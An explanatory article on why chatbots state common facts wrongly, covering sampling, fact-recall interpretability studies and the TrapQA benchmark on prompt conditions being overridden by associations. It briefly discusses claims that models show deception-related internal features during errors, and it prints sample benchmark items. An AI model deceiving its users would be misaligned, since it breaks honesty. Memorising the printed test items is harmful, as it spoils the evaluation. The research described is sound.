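# Why a chatbot might answer a simple factual question wrongly, and what is known about the causes

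## What kind of mistake is it to call Tokyo the best food city in America?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Many concern facts that few people know offhand, such as a stranger's date of birth. Others are odder because they concern common knowledge that the same chatbot states correctly when asked directly.

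Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best food city in America and it answers "Tokyo". Any current model can correctly answer that Tokyo is in Japan. The example is only an illustration. No published record identifies the model, the exact wording of the question or the rest of the conversation, so nobody can say what caused that particular answer. The closest published example is the Silicon Gaze report of early 2026, for which researchers had ChatGPT compare large American cities on many traits. Philadelphia came fifth for pizza, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and San Francisco got credit for a trendsetting food scene, according to Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026). But the researchers picked the cities beforehand, so Tokyo was not a possible answer.

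Calling Tokyo the best food city in America is a factual mistake, because Tokyo is not in America, whether "America" means the United States or both continents. The "best food city" part of the question asks for an opinion, and Tokyo is a respectable answer. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo Named Best Overall Destination at TOURISE AWARDS 2025* reports that the city won the food and culinary prize at a Saudi-backed tourism award in 2025 and has had more Michelin-starred restaurants than any other city for 19 years running. In 2024 the American magazine *Food & Wine* got both the opinion and the location right by putting Tokyo first on its list of "international" cities, according to Bergström's *Tokyo Named #1 City for Food and Drink*.

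The question "What is the best food city in America?" has no single right answer, unlike "What is the capital of Peru?" People can disagree over New Orleans and New York, but either city answers the question. "Tokyo" is a defensible answer to a different question, "What is the best food city?"

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot of this sort runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. The model computes these probabilities from its weights, a huge set of numbers that hold whatever it has learned. It has no separate table of facts where it could look up Tokyo.

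Training sets the model's weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Scott Alexander describes this process briefly in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are noise. After each miss, the training process shifts the weights slightly towards the pattern that would have got the token right, and after trillions of tokens the predictions are often good.

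During pretraining, the model spreads probability over all tokens rather than naming a single one, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A model that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, and a model that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, count this among the causes of false answers, since a false sentence can still be likely.

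A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. The later stages, called post-training, use examples, ratings and rewards to turn it into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) says that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to *A brief(ish) introduction to LM psychology* (2026), human ratings now supply little or none of the training signal at the leading companies, although popular accounts tend to credit human raters with this work.

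Now the user types the question, and the model computes probabilities for the first token of its reply. Here is an invented list, which treats each city's name as one token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| New York | 0.40 |
| New Orleans | 0.25 |
| Chicago | 0.20 |
| Los Angeles | 0.11 |
| Tokyo | 0.04 |

The software around the model then samples a token, meaning that it picks one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and has the model compute a new list for the next one. On these figures, one user in 25 would read "Tokyo", and the other 24 would see nothing wrong. A setting called temperature changes the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, Tokyo's probability drops to about 0.6 percent; at 2 it rises to about 9 percent.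 At zero the software always takes the most probable token.

A model set to temperature zero can still answer wrongly. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post, discusses a question whose correct answer was 1,611 metres, though a figure of 1,622 metres was also in circulation. The model gave some probability to each. At temperature zero it always produced the correct figure, but the post warns that a slight change of wording can make the wrong figure more probable, and the model then always produces that one. Temperature zero can also produce a wrong answer when a question has several acceptable ones. If five American cities shared 80 percent of the probability equally, each would have 16 percent, and the model would choose Tokyo with the remaining 20 percent, even though it had put most of its probability on American cities.

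Training is so expensive that companies repeat it only at intervals, and the weights hold nothing from after the cut-off date. Many chatbots can also search the web, which partly makes up for this. The software fetches pages and inserts them into the text that the model reads, as a commenter explains in a forum thread on *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took twenty minutes*. The model then predicts tokens as before, but from a longer text. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, says that search can improve accuracy but finds that false answers persist, because the model still produces only a likely next word.

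### Four kinds of wrong answer

The simplest case is an obscure fact that the model never learned. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a chatbot, when asked for one man's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. If a birthday appears in the training text only once or twice, or never, the model's weights contain nothing that could single out one date from 365. One would expect varying answers when knowledge is missing in this way.

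When many people repeat a falsehood, a model has plenty of text to draw on, but the text is wrong. Duke University Libraries gives the claim that the moon landing was faked as an example of what a model might pick up this way. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began putting the claims it was checking to several chatbots, and it counted 39 major errors in five months. In one error that fits this pattern, a Gemini model produced the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and voiced concerns about the mayor's policies. It linked to fake news articles, of the kind Full Fact regularly debunks, as evidence.

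Some wrong answers used to be right. Pesaranghader and Li imagine a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25 percent, which was correct in its training data, when the current rate is 5 percent. For this kind of error, they argue that looking up the current figure is better than retraining the whole model.

Finally, a model can fail to use a fact stored in its weights. Early in 2026, a question circulated on social media asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Some chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. Those models had very likely learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. An article from IBM quotes a specialist who found the failures mostly in smaller models and in models with "thinking" switched off. In this mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The more tokens the model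 can use on the problem, he said, the more likely it is to get the answer. This is consistent with the models having the fact but not using it, since extra steps add no new information about cars.

Some real errors are hard to classify. Axios' *What Pittsburgh's Rainforest Cafe mystery taught us about trusting AI* (2026) reports that Google's AI overview, the generated summary above the search results, included the false claim that Pittsburgh used to have a branch of the Rainforest Cafe restaurant chain. The reporters spent two weeks searching archives and property records and making phone calls before the chain's owner told them definitively that the city never had one. The error could be explained by the model lacking an obscure fact. But some Axios readers said they remembered the restaurant, and if people had written such memories online, the overview may have been repeating a popular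 falsehood.

Calling Tokyo the best food city in America is probably a failure to apply a known fact, like the car wash error. The other explanations don't fit, because Tokyo's location is not obscure, hardly anybody claims that it is an American city, and its location has not changed. This classification is provisional because it assumes that the unidentified model would have correctly answered a separate probe question, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", and nobody can go back and ask it. Even if the model had answered correctly, a single wrong answer does not reveal its own cause. A strong association between Tokyo and good food may have outweighed "in America", the user may have spent the previous ten minutes asking about Japan, or random sampling may have produced a wrong answer that comes up only once in 25 tries.

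A model can know a fact and still fail to use it, if "know" means only that the weights hold the fact. Reliable answers to the probe question are evidence that they do. In the comments on Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, one reader wrote that a model often does know the answer and "gets its wires crossed", since asking again tends to bring the right information. Another replied that this makes no sense, because a language model can only give the next most probable token. But right answers also consist of probable tokens, so this objection doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

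### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" covers. *New sources of inaccuracy* defines it as output that appears plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Pesaranghader and Li include anything factually incorrect, inconsistent, or unsupported by the supplied text or by real-world knowledge. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination under the broader definition but may not be one under the narrower, because an American reader would not find it plausible.

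Alexander objects to the word "hallucination". He thinks it makes models seem crazy, and he complains that people who regard them as blind pattern-matchers take hallucinations as proof. He prefers "shameless guesses", and compares them to guesses on a school test. A pupil who has no idea who negotiated some treaty could write "John Smith" and, by his estimate, be right about once in 10,000 times, which is better than leaving the answer blank. Most pupils are too embarrassed to do this. In his account, a model has no embarrassment, and its training rewards correct guesses without punishing incorrect ones. Models guess less than this would predict because, he says, companies train much of the habit out of them in post-training.

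He first planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" because researchers who look inside a model during such an error see activity in features, or internal signals, related to deception. Friends talked him out of it because a liar is withholding a better answer, whereas the model has no better answer to give.

His account of training is too simple. Commenters pointed out that pretraining does penalise wrong guesses, because it scores a model on the probability it gave to the true next token. A model scores best under that rule when its probabilities reflect its actual uncertainty. The claim that wrong guesses go unpenalised is more accurate for tests that give points only for right answers. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) mainly criticise these tests in the research paper behind OpenAI's post, arguing that such grading rewards guessing.

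The rival proposal in the comments on Astral Codex Ten was "confabulation", the term neurologists and psychologists use for producing false memories or explanations without intending to deceive. Its chief advocate cited the memory researchers Gilboa and Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying", and the split-brain patients of the 1970s, whose left hemispheres invented reasons for actions that their right hemispheres had begun. In response to the evidence about deception, the same commenter argued that an internal difference in a model does not establish that the model "knows" its answer is false, because brain scans can show a difference between true and false recollections even when the person vouches equally for both. That seems right, and it weakens the case for calling these errors "lies" more than the case for calling them "guesses".

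Others saw the new term as a whitewash, a fresh name for something with a bad reputation. One of them preferred to keep "hallucination", arguing that the program does nothing knowingly, so words like "lie" credit it with too much. A post on a computer-networking blog, *Worth Reading* (2026), objects to "hallucination" because people are not always responsible for their hallucinations, so the word suits companies that want to avoid responsibility for their products. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, and hold that even a model's true statements are true by accident.

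Much of this disagreement over terms is about the reputations of models or companies. Where the terms make different claims about what happened, the example helps somewhat in choosing between them. "Guess" describes the birthday error well because the model had no better answer to give. It describes the Tokyo error badly if the model's weights did hold the city's location, because the model then had the information it needed to rule Tokyo out. "Confabulation" can describe both errors.

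## How does a model recall a fact, and where can recall fail?

To answer a factual question, such as where Tokyo is, a language model has to reconstruct the fact from its weights. Researchers have worked out a good part of how this happens, mostly by disabling parts of small models and seeing how that affects the answer.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the small models discussed here. Each layer adds to the representation in two ways. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time, can add information stored in the weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into probabilities for the next token.

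### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and its owner is the attribute to be recalled. They used two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion, and about 1,200 prompts for each. The models completed all of these prompts correctly, so the study describes successful recall.

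Their main technique was to stop the final token from receiving information from chosen earlier tokens, over a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability of the right answer falls sharply, the model needed information from those tokens at those layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the rest of the prompt ("is owned by") in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. Information about what is being asked therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject.

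They also examined what information had accumulated at the subject's last token by then. The step that normally turns the final representation into output words can be applied to the representation at any earlier layer. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, this produced words such as "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the subject's representation before the first layer, the share was only about 4 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. Most of the added information came from the early MLPs.

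The early layers gather a lot of information about the subject, the request reaches the final token, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the request. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions, and the model made the rest in some other way.

A model processes text from left to right. When the subject comes first, as in the "Beats Music" prompt, the early layers gather information about it before the model has information about what the prompt will ask. They can't gather only the relevant fact, so later layers have to select it. Recall can therefore fail because the early layers gather too little or because the later layers select the wrong thing.

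The Tokyo question requires the model to get from a description to a city's name, whereas the experiment went from a name to one of its attributes. This difference in direction affects how often models succeed.

### How a wrong answer can win the addition

The selection step seems to work by adding up scores from several parts of the model. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads drew on "Colosseum" and raised the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others drew on "country" and raised the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and many other countries, largely regardless of the subject. "Italy" scored highest because both groups raised its score. A further group of heads drew on both the subject and the word "country", and the MLPs raised the scores of countries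 in general. Most of these contributions would not have produced the right answer alone.

The attention heads that draw on the subject supply much the same attributes whatever the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This usually does no harm, because other parts of the model raise the scores of country names and not of "basketball". But irrelevant facts about the subject still end up among the higher-scoring tokens, and only the other contributions keep the model from choosing them.

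To get from points to probabilities, a model applies a function called softmax. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the total score of token *i* and *p*ᵢ is its probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that scores two points higher is about 7.4 times as probable.

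Here is how that could produce "Tokyo". All the numbers are invented, and the example pretends that only three cities are in the running.

| City | Points from "best food city" | Points from "America" | Total | Probability | Probability with "America" cut to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8% | 48% |
| New York | 4 | 3 | 7 | 57% | 32% |
| New Orleans | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 35% | 20% |

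Tokyo has the strongest link to good food, but the other cities get three points each for being in America and overtake it. If something weakens the "America" contribution to a fifth, New York and New Orleans get only 0.6 points each from it, which brings their totals to 4.6 and 4.1. Tokyo still has 5 points, so it now leads with about 48 percent.

Tokyo overtakes New York once the "America" points fall below a third of their normal value, so they don't have to disappear completely. At half their normal value, New York is still ahead, but a chatbot that samples its answers would name Tokyo about 27 percent of the time. The model has lost no facts. The same weights could still give "Japan" with near certainty if someone asked where Tokyo is.

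A real model is messier than this example. It has no single component for "America", and the contributions of its components aren't cleanly separate. Chughtai and colleagues found that what is asked can change how strongly a head attends to the subject, and so how many points it contributes. The word "America" might also subtract points from Tokyo instead of adding none. The example shows that this kind of error is possible, but not how often it occurs.

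### What has held up in newer models

Both studies are early and used small models. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten set of prompts and only briefly checked other models. Later work supports the general account but complicates the idea that a fact is stored in one place.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, again choosing ones that the models completed correctly. They froze the subject's representation at a given layer, so that later layers could not develop it, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, so the gathering finishes early, as the 2023 study had suggested.

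But no single layer was enough. The subject usually had to pass through several, though in many cases it could skip some in between. In 80 percent of cases for LLaMA and 83 percent for Qwen, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, generally deeper in the model, that could produce the same fact. It isn't clear whether a model uses this second set in normal operation or only when an experimenter interferes with the first.

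Where facts are stored also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention. A precise account of recall in one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, and most such accounts come from models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots.

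### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes a well-known experiment on a commercial model. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the answer, Austin, by working out that Dallas is in Texas, a word the prompt doesn't contain, and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also go straight to Austin without identifying the state, if its training text had linked Dallas, capitals and Austin closely enough.

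The researchers drew an attribution graph, a partial map of the internal steps behind one output. They made it with a stand-in for the model that is easier to read. In the graph, signals for "Dallas" activated signals for "Texas", which combined with signals for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

A map like this could be misleading, so the researchers tested it. They suppressed the model's signals for Texas and put in signals for California, leaving the prompt unchanged. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the map alone, because if the Texas signals had been only a by-product of reading "Dallas", replacing them would not have changed the answer to California's capital.

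*ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing such graphs automatically, reports that researchers found the same two steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the model first recalls the state and then its capital. People interpreted the graphs by hand in both cases.

The Dallas experiment shows that a fact can affect an answer without appearing in the question or the answer, if the model activates it at the right moment. For the food question, the equivalent fact would be that Tokyo is in Japan. A model might produce "Tokyo" from the "best food city" part without activating that fact, or it might activate the fact too weakly or too late to change the answer, and the user couldn't tell which had happened.

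### Did the model lack the fact or fail to use it?

Some wrong answers, like the birthday error, occur because the model lacks the fact. Others are recall failures, in which the weights hold the fact but the model doesn't use it. A model that lacks a fact needs more training or a web search, or it should abstain, while a model that has the fact may only need a better prompt. Several groups have tried to measure how common each problem is, but they report percentages of different things.

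Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for where recall fails. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts to versions of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J with 6 to 7 billion weights, and collected the wrong answers. For each one, they checked whether the right answer had ever been among the top 1 percent of tokens in what the MLPs contributed at the subject's last token. If it had not, they classed the error as an early failure, in which the model gathered too little about the subject. Otherwise, they classed it as a late failure, in which the model had the right answer available but gave another.

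Late failures made up 78 percent of the errors in Llama-2 and 70 percent in Pythia, but only 33 percent in GPT-J. In late failures, the subject tended to be more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Late failures were also easier to undo. Adding random noise to the subject's starting representation made the model prefer the right answer about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for early failures.

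These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. The top 1 percent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "France" could rank among them even if the model doesn't have the particular fact. An early failure doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, since the weights might hold a fact that the early layers did not retrieve this time. Yu and colleagues show that models can fail at two different stages, which doesn't establish whether they have the knowledge.

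Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, addressed that question more directly. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B many trivia and search-engine questions, six times each. They counted a model as reliably knowing an answer if it was right all six times and as lacking the knowledge if it was never right, and they set aside everything in between. Then they asked each model the questions it reliably knew again, with different text before them.

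The models got between 4 and 24 percent of these known questions wrong. They erred most often when the researchers first showed them three false answers to other questions, such as that the element with the symbol H is helium. But after a harmless instruction to be factual and precise, accompanied by an example, they still got 4 to 5 percent of the trivia questions and 8 to 12 percent of the search questions wrong. In one case, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

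That 24 percent is a share of the questions a model reliably knew, not of all errors. Still, the distinction between errors on known questions and errors from missing knowledge seems real, because the same remedy affected them differently. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any issues in the text. It corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and set-up, but never more than about 3 percent of those where the knowledge was missing.

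They also found that models differ in which known questions they get wrong. Two models both knew about 80 percent of the trivia questions that at least one of them knew. Of the known questions that at least one got wrong, both got at most 36 percent wrong. So asking another chatbot the food question today would reveal little about the unidentified one that said "Tokyo".

The most useful evidence on larger models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing word and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about that word. A model passed if it was mostly right on either task over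 eight attempts. To count as knowing the fact, it had to be mostly right on four questions without the passage. Two of these followed the order of the original text (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

By this measure, the strongest models held 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed the question test on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Recall failures accounted for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors. Missing knowledge was a much bigger problem in small models. The smallest Gemma3 model, with one billion weights, lacked 85 percent of the facts, while the 27-billion version lacked 23 percent.

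Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro held 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited, but it could directly recall 85 percent of the popular facts it held and only 63 percent of the rare ones. Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of the facts it held when the question ran forwards and 74 percent when it ran in reverse. Given a list of possible answers, however, the models did about as well in reverse as forwards, or better, so they could recognise an answer such as "Oasis" even when they could not produce it.

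This may be relevant to the Tokyo error, because going from a description to a city is somewhat like answering a reverse question. A model might answer "Is Tokyo in America?" easily but do worse at naming a city that fits every part of a description. The comparison is loose because each question in the study had exactly one right answer, while the food question has several acceptable ones.

The test somewhat overstates how common recall failures are. A model had to succeed at only one of two tasks, with the original passage to help it, to show that it held a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to show that it knew the fact. This difference in strictness explains some of the gap between the facts models held and the facts they knew. Companies also make sure to train on Wikipedia, so the share of missing knowledge would surely be higher for private individuals' birthdays. Still,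 I don't expect these objections to account for a gap this large in the strongest models, and missing knowledge now looks like a poor default explanation for their errors on well-documented facts.

### What reasoning before the answer recovers

Calderon and colleagues found that when models built for thinking wrote out intermediate steps before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they held but could not recall directly. For facts the models didn't appear to hold, thinking helped in at most about 20 percent of cases. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It added 20 percentage points for Gemini-3-Pro on rare facts, compared with 11 on popular ones, and reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

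It is odd that thinking helps here, because a question like where Oasis first played doesn't require step-by-step reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemini-2.5-Flash and found two explanations.

One is that more tokens give the model more computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a set of 1,000 hard factual questions rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler. A single "Let me think." helped less, and beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler the benefit began to shrink. The specialist whom IBM quoted on the car wash question had suggested that extra tokens help, and here they helped even though they contained no reasoning.

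The other explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. The model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but got it right when it first listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning, and more than meaningless text of similar length did.

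The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the hard questions, 41 percent of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26 percent when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. However, a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

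In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions and found that, by default, the models did not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Further training that rewards correct answers can improve this reasoning.

If a model answering the food question first listed American cities, "New York" and "New Orleans" would be in the text it uses to predict its answer, which should make either of them more likely. If it first listed the world's great food cities, every statement in its reasoning could be true, but "Tokyo" would probably top the list.

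## Can a strong association override a condition stated in the question?

The question "What is the best food city in America?" limits the answer to American cities. If a chatbot answers "Tokyo," the association between Tokyo and good food may have outweighed that condition.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) states this kind of explanation mathematically and looks for such errors in commercial models. It uses the term "inference misalignment" for cases where the associations learned in training favour a different answer from the one the question supports.

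### A shortcut competes with the condition

The car wash question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In Hu and colleagues' account, some feature of the prompt, called a key, indicates what sort of question this is and brings up a task, meaning the rule or relation that produces the answer. Here, "50 metres" brings up the rule that people walk short distances, while "car wash" brings up the rule that the car has to be there.

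A model doesn't have to settle on one key and one task. It can give some weight to each pair, and the probability of an answer is then a weighted sum:

P(*y* | *z*) = Σ P(*k*, *t* | *z*) × P(*y* | *z*; *k*, *t*)

Here *z* is the prompt, *y* an answer, *k* a key and *t* a task. The first factor is the pair's weight given the prompt. The second is the probability of the answer if the model follows that pair.

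The theory connects these weights to the training text. Let π(*k*, *t*) be the frequency of a pair in that text, *k*ₛ and *t*ₛ the shortcut pair, which leads to the wrong answer *y*ₛ, and *k*\* and *t*\* the pair that respects the condition and leads to the right answer *y*\*. Theorem 3.4 then states:

P(*y*ₛ | *z*) / P(*y*\* | *z*) ≳ [π(*k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / π(*k*\*, *t*\*)] × [P(*y*ₛ | *z*; *k*ₛ, *t*ₛ) / P(*y*\* | *z*; *k*\*, *t*\*)] ≳ 1

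The sign ≳ means "is at least roughly". The wrong answer's probability, divided by the right answer's, is at least roughly the product of two ratios: how much more common the shortcut is in the training text than the correct pair, and how much more strongly it leads to its answer. If the shortcut is six times as common and both pairs lead equally strongly to their answers, the wrong answer is about six times as probable as the right one, or 86 percent against 14.

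A model can go wrong at either step. In the car wash example, the distance outweighs the more important key. Hu and colleagues also imagine a question asking which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The model may still pick Einstein, because texts about special relativity nearly always link it to him and rarely to people who did not formulate it.

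### The theorem assumes most of its conclusion

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which weights each pair by how common it was in training and how well it fits the prompt. Hu and colleagues then assume that both candidates fit the prompt equally well, so the fit cancels out and their relative weight depends only on how common each was in training.

The theorem proves that frequency decides the answer if the question's wording has no influence. That is close to assuming the conclusion, since a condition is put in a question to change which answer is more likely, and whether it does is what we wanted to know. If the shortcut is six times as common as the correct pair, but the words "in America" fit the correct pair 50 times better, the right answer is about eight times as likely as the wrong one.

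Hu and colleagues say the assumption can fail when the two keys often appeared together in the training text, because the model may have learned which of them matters in that combination. It can then avoid the error. They also prove a version with a looser assumption, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any pair by up to some factor *B*. The shortcut is then sure to dominate only if it is more than *B*² times as common as the correct pair. If *B* is 10, it must be more than 100 times as common.

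I find the looser version much easier to believe, but we can predict very little from it until someone measures *B* and the frequencies. Hu and colleagues measured neither, because they studied only the models' answers and could not examine the training text. They call their evidence behavioural and don't claim that unequal frequencies are the only cause of the errors they found.

### Two scientists and one disqualifying fact

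Their evidence comes from TrapQA, a pair of tests run without web search. One of them, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions, each offering a choice between two similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Nearly everything in the description fits both men, so the answer depends on the prize.

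For each question, the researchers also asked two true-or-false questions, one about each scientist, to test whether the model had the facts that decide the answer. They tested four model families, each with less thinking and with more.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when both probes were right | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
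| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

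In six of the eight settings, most errors were on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. At most 5.5 percent of any model's errors were on questions where it had answered both probes wrong. So the errors are largely recall failures, like those Simhi and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues found by other methods.

True-or-false probes are easy to guess, though. A model that has learned the fact about one scientist and guesses about the other will get both probes right half the time. Guessing could substantially affect the results for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, which got exactly one probe right on 39 percent of the questions. It matters much less for Gemini, which got both right on at least 97 percent.

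The researchers also ran the test with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight settings then produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.38 percent. This is strong evidence that the models can apply the condition when the prompt supplies the facts. Their difficulty is recalling the right fact while choosing between two people.

In every setting, when a model got only one of the two probes right, it made more errors if it lacked the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than if it lacked the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rates were 46 percent and 32 percent, respectively. In the food question, the fact that rules out the wrong answer is that Tokyo is in Japan.

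The closest thing to a test of whether frequency explains the errors, as the theorem implies, is a comparison by fame. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply favoured the name that appeared most often in their training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking was wrong 17 percent of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34 percent of the time otherwise. The other seven settings showed the same pattern.

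Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role, not fame in general. They may be right, but they didn't measure those links either. A simpler explanation is that models recall more about famous people and so can rule them out more easily, which fits what Calderon and colleagues found about rare facts.

All eight settings missed the same ten questions. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models use the same shortcuts. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but very hard questions or a few faulty ones could also explain it. Gemini helped write the questions, which is another reason not to read much into its low error rates.

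### Walking to the car wash

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original car wash post of February 2026 recommended walking. It also reports that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly across repeated trials.

Hu and colleagues use the question to illustrate their theory and test the idea on 500 others. Those 500 form Real-Life Constrained QA, the other half of TrapQA. The researchers looked for tempting shortcuts in a large collection of words that people associate with one another. GPT turned these associations into everyday dilemmas with two options, Claude proofread the dilemmas, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it.

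DeepSeek-chat chose wrongly on 36.4 percent of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2 percent, GPT-5.2 on 8.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 3.6 percent. Of the 500 questions, 211 were missed by at least one model. This test had no probe questions, so the claim that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it rests on the knowledge being so ordinary. Some answers in the answer key are also debatable. One question asks how to tell a projection operator, busy running live supertitles, where a backup cable is. The key says to send a message over the show chat, but plenty of people would walk over and whisper.

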